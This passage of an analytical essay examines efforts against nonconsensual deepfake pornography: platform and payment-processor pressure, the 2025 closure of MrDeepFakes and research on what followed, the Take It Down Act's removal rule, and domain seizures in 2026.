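Social platforms also send visitors to the tools through ordinary posts and videos. In its July 2026 report, ISD counted almost 5.8 million visits from social media to the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026. YouTube accounted for 1.82 million, X for 1.3 million, Reddit for 691,000 and Facebook for 464,000.

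This was only 3.6% of all visits to the ten sites. Unpaid search results brought about seven times as many, though some of those searchers may have first heard of a tool on YouTube. The figures also leave out much of what happens in private groups and encrypted chats.

Some visitors may have had innocent purposes, since ISD included image editors and face-swap tools that people can misuse, as well as sites that openly promise to undress women. This probably helps explain why its ten sites received about 54 million visits a month, while ten leading nudify sites that Indicator tracked had just over 10 million in October 2025. Traffic to Indicator's ten had grown by 4% in six months, despite the year's new laws and platform promises.

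YouTube already bans links to sexually explicit sites, yet ISD easily found videos promoting nudify tools and offering discount codes. X has similar rules against links to harmful sites, but one nudify site had at least five coordinated accounts there that published more than 1,100 promotional posts in about three months.

Removing the accounts would help, but many sites also pay outsiders to promote the sites. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40% of what new customers spend. Anyone can open a new account and share another link, so platforms would do better to block the sites' addresses as well. The owners could register new addresses, but the old links and videos would no longer bring them customers.

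### Steam, itch.io and the risk of private censorship

Companies that can cut off a deepfake site can also cut off lawful work, as happened to many makers of adult video games in July 2025. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had urged Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for stores that sold games about rape and incest. Within weeks Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed hundreds of titles. A smaller store, itch.io, then hid everything marked as adult from its search pages (Delaney, 2026, *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*).

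In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for the sudden change and blamed scrutiny from payment processors. The complaints had begun with a single game, which itch.io had already banned in April.

*Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager with an eating disorder, was among the hidden games. Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center and had advised the game's maker, told 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* that nobody knew exactly what the payment companies objected to. She called the result an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency". A petition against the payment companies' interference collected more than 260,000 signatures, over four times as many as #BlockMrDeepfakes.

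Mastercard's rules give it a lot of freedom to do this. As the American free-speech group FIRE points out, they forbid anything that may damage the company's reputation "in the opinion of the Corporation". Under such a rule, a developer who has broken no law can lose their income and have no court to appeal to.

Civitai's experience supports the objection too. Payment pressure led the site to ban several fetishes, including ones that involve diapers, before it banned models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The fetish bans applied even to images that showed no real person.

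The attorneys general tried to avoid this problem by saying they respected the companies' First Amendment rights and were only asking them to treat deepfakes like other harmful content. But a request from 47 law enforcement officials is hard for a company to ignore, and officials could use the same method against lawful speech they have no power to ban. Payment Expert mentions Operation Choke Point, an earlier case in which critics accused US regulators of improperly pressuring banks and payment processors.

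Compton distinguished dedicated sites from general forums, which she was reluctant to close, and that distinction answers much of this objection. Itch.io is a general store, and the trouble there arose because it hid a huge range of work to satisfy complaints about some of it. If Visa makes processors drop a site that exists to sell deepfake abuse, few people lose anything they had a right to sell. 404 Media made a similar distinction between Civitai's models, which people had used to hurt real women, and the games on Steam, which harmed no specific person.

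Payment companies still have to apply the distinction carefully. The petition names only two of its 9,500 sites, and no payment company should cut off the rest without checking them. Companies can fairly treat a site that advertises undressing women from their photos as dedicated to abuse, but general image editors that people misuse need better safeguards. A payment company should also publish its rule and give the site's owner a chance to show that the company has made a mistake.

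Under the Online Safety Act, the British regulator Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to cut off a service that fails to meet its duties. Going to court is slower than a decision by Mastercard, but a judge has to be satisfied that the law allows the order.

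## The closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025: causes, reactions and what followed

CBS News reported in *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support* that visitors to MrDeepFakes found a shutdown notice on 4 May 2025. The operators wrote that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that lost data had made it impossible to continue. According to NPR, they promised not to relaunch and warned that any site claiming to be a new version was fake.

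Nobody appears to have named the provider since. That week, 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody knew which service had cut the site off, or why. Wikipedia's *MrDeepFakes* still called the provider "unspecified" in April 2026.

People could still load the closure notice, so the site had kept its address and at least one working server. Losing a payment processor would not have destroyed any files. The lost supplier was most likely a company that stored the videos, though operators who wanted to carry on would normally have kept copies elsewhere. They also had a reason to blame a supplier, because it let them leave without admitting that they feared exposure.

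### Why the site closed

The notice is the only public evidence that a provider withdrew. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show why the provider acted that week. The provider may have been enforcing its own rules, or someone may have alerted it.

The closure's connection to the journalists' investigation is better documented. In January 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel said it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. The Canadian broadcaster CBC then worked with Bellingcat and two Danish outlets, Politiken and Tjekdet. Using public records and forensic analysis of the site, they concluded that a hospital pharmacist who lived near Toronto had a central role in running it. *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) reports that CBC journalists emailed him several times over a period of weeks. Trackers in the emails indicated that he had opened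 them, but he never replied. The site closed days before CBC published his name on 7 May.

Bellingcat (2025) suggested in a social media thread that day that the closure "seems related to our investigation", because it came soon after the reporters had approached him. Bellingcat inferred this from the timing and had an interest in taking credit. Still, he had an obvious motive to close the site if he expected the reporters to publish his name. Der Spiegel's report in January had not led him to close it, perhaps because the public still didn't know who he was.

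The Take It Down Act, which was not yet law, is another possible cause. The Senate passed it on 13 February and the House of Representatives on 28 April, six days before the notice appeared. President Trump signed it on 19 May. Companies sometimes act before a law takes effect, and Civitai partly blamed new laws when it banned models of real people that month. But the vote would probably have worried an American supplier more than a Canadian operator, since sharing sexual deepfakes was not then a crime in Canada. CBS found it unclear whether the bill was connected to the closure, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe the link as unconfirmed.

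Campaign pressure is the explanation for the closure with the least evidence. My Image My Choice's petition asked Google, Verizon and Visa to block the site, but the measures it proposed would not have caused data loss. Campaigners helped make MrDeepFakes notorious, which may have encouraged reporters and lawmakers to pursue it. There is no public evidence that the provider knew about the petition.

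The House vote, the reporters' emails and the shutdown all happened within a few weeks, so timing alone can't establish whether the vote or the emails led to the shutdown, and both may have contributed. For example, a reporter's question could have alerted a provider that was already nervous about the new law, but this is a guess.

### Reactions

Neither Compton nor My Image My Choice appears to have commented publicly on the closure, although the 2026 podcast series *Understood* uses material from her film. Farid's reaction came closest to her argument. According to TechIssuesToday, he told 404 Media that the closure was an "important victory for victims" but "far too little and far too long in the making". He wanted the technology companies, financial services and advertisers that had enabled such sites to take more responsibility.

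Ajder, the deepfake researcher, told CBS that the closure was "a moment to celebrate" because MrDeepFakes had been the "central node" of deepfake abuse. He expected its users to scatter to less mainstream places such as Telegram, and doubted that any successor would become as big or prominent.

SWGfL, the British charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, was more cautious. Its *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains* welcomed the closure as a milestone but called it "only one small brick removed from a towering wall". The charity argued that most tools for making this material are on reputable platforms that fail to enforce their own terms, a complaint similar to the petition's about company policies. It also called for a law requiring platforms that host media to adopt StopNCII, its own service.

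BWSS, a Canadian women's support group, credited the journalists with the closure. It wrote in *Deepfakes, Digital Violence, and the War on Women's Bodies* that the site had lasted because it was profitable "until someone forced the curtain back".

Some politicians wanted the pharmacist prosecuted. A Danish member of parliament asked for his extradition in May 2025, and Dutch members did the same in August. His employer put him on leave, and he reportedly left the job soon afterwards. In September, Australia fined a prolific former user of the site A$343,500. Compton had doubted that police would catch deepfake makers who hide behind VPNs. This case shows that the authorities can sometimes reach them, though the site had more than 650,000 users.

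### Whether the abuse fell

If the notice is true, the closure supports part of Compton's case, because one company's withdrawal ended the largest site of its kind. CBC put the site's total views since 2018 at more than two billion. But Compton wants companies to act because she expects this to reduce the abuse, and the evidence that it does is much less encouraging.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured activity on three other forums between November 2024 and September 2025. For each forum, they combined sections on other kinds of pornography, weighting them to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. They used this combination to predict the deepfake section's activity without the vote and the closure, then compared the prediction with what people actually posted.

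The deepfake section of a large forum for sexual media received 737 more posts a week than predicted, along with 111 more newly active contributors. That was about 17,000 extra posts over the 23 weeks studied, equal to roughly a third of all the posts researchers had counted on MrDeepFakes in 2023. On a second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week above the prediction, though the tag may include images of people who don't exist. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,300 extra posts a week.

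The researchers checked whether chance could explain the gaps by repeating the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had affected those instead. On the large forum, the deepfake section deviated from its prediction more than any of the 26 others, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The 4chan result also ranked first, but with only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible p-value was 0.1.

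The study is good evidence that deepfake abuse did not fall on these forums, but weaker evidence that the closure made it rise. Activity on the large forum began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, well before either event, and 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April. AI tools were also improving quickly during this period, which would have helped deepfake sections grow faster than ordinary pornography sections even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

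The researchers counted posts and contributors but not viewers. Anyone could find MrDeepFakes through Google and watch its videos, whereas the large forum shows its deepfake section only to registered users. Casual viewing may therefore have fallen while posting increased, which would fit Ajder's prediction.

The closure probably helped women who aren't famous the least. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1% requested sexual fakes. Most targets were private individuals, whom the men asking often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. MrDeepFakes excluded such women, at least officially, so much of this abuse was already happening elsewhere.

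Sites offering nudify tools also had a large audience of their own. In its 2025 study, ISD used Similarweb's estimates and found that 31 of these sites received almost 21 million visits in total in May 2025, the month MrDeepFakes closed. Individual sites received between 375 and almost 4 million. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the closure affected this traffic.

ISD also found that closures can publicise other tools. In 2019 the creator of an early nudify app withdrew it the day after an article about it appeared. Mentions of the app on 4chan's request board reached 4,705 in the following week. Sellers of newer tools still put the names of defunct ones in their adverts on X to attract people searching for the old tools. The operators of MrDeepFakes were probably right to expect imitators.

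People could also still download image models. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford study by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell published in May 2025, found nearly 35,000 models of real people, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers. The download figure doesn't measure how many fakes people made. Closing MrDeepFakes did not remove the models people had already downloaded, and neither did Civitai's later ban.

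Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted the closure as progress in limiting the spread of deepfakes in 2025, but found that making them was as easy as ever.

### What the 48-hour rule covers

The Take It Down Act mostly doesn't reach the companies that Compton criticises, though it might have achieved more than the closure if it had. AGORA's *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)*, a database copy of the law, requires public websites and apps to remove nonconsensual intimate images if they mainly provide a forum for users' content, or if they publish, host or make available such images as a regular part of their business. MrDeepFakes would have qualified on both grounds.

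The person shown, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image and states that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

The Act expressly excludes broadband providers, so its removal rule does not apply to Verizon when it connects people to the internet. The other exclusions are narrow, and the law firm ZwillGen points out that small businesses and encrypted platforms get no exemption. But the rule covers only companies that fit the Act's definition, which does not mention search engines, hosting providers or payment processors.

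Payment processors seem clearly outside the clause, since they neither run a forum nor show the images. The clause seems to be aimed at sites that deal in this material, though a victim's lawyer could argue, at a stretch, that Google "makes available" such images in the course of its business. An ordinary hosting provider could also say that it doesn't deal in this material, but a host that deliberately seeks out abuse sites might find that harder to argue.

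The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court could read the removal rule as excluding deepfakes, because the rule mentions only "intimate visual depictions", which the criminal part of the Act distinguishes from "digital forgeries". Reading the rule to include deepfakes seems better, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The Act also doesn't specify how the removal rule fits with Section 230.

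Even a clear duty would have limited effect on some of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. The large forum has no formal way to request a removal and appears to ignore requests, while 4chan's posts often disappear before anyone could process a request. The researchers found no sign of removals on any of the three forums, but their data ended almost eight months before the duty began.

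### Seizures in 2026

American authorities have had more success with the criminal part of the Act, which makes it an offence to publish a realistic sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent if publishing it is meant to cause harm or does cause harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. In June 2026 they used it for the first time to seize domains, taking two that published deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had told them about the material, and they shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

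French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on the main site, showing 14,000 people, more than three times the number researchers had found named on MrDeepFakes. Malwarebytes reported in *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) that the main site had four million views a month and that police found about $64,000 of its advertising income, in cryptocurrency, at the man's home. This income supports Farid's view that advertisers share some of the responsibility.

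Three months later, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized 12 more domains under a court order. The sites depicted about 1,200 people and were almost entirely dedicated to deepfake abuse. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that the District Attorney would not say whether arrests or charges would follow.

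A seizure takes away a site's address but may leave its files untouched, so the owner can try to reopen it under another name. The Manhattan office says it will watch for this. The June shutdown looks more likely to last, because police also arrested the alleged operator. A court approved both seizures, which avoids much of the problem with leaving such decisions to Visa or Mastercard.

Other dedicated sites still rely on well-known companies. Farid and two researchers at Lancaster University checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites hosting deepfake abuse, 38 of them dedicated to it. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that Cloudflare was the hosting provider they identified most often. Proton Mail was the email provider they identified most often, and Google led for both advertising and security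 certificates, which let browsers make encrypted connections. Other companies offer free certificates and email accounts, so a site that lost either could easily replace it.
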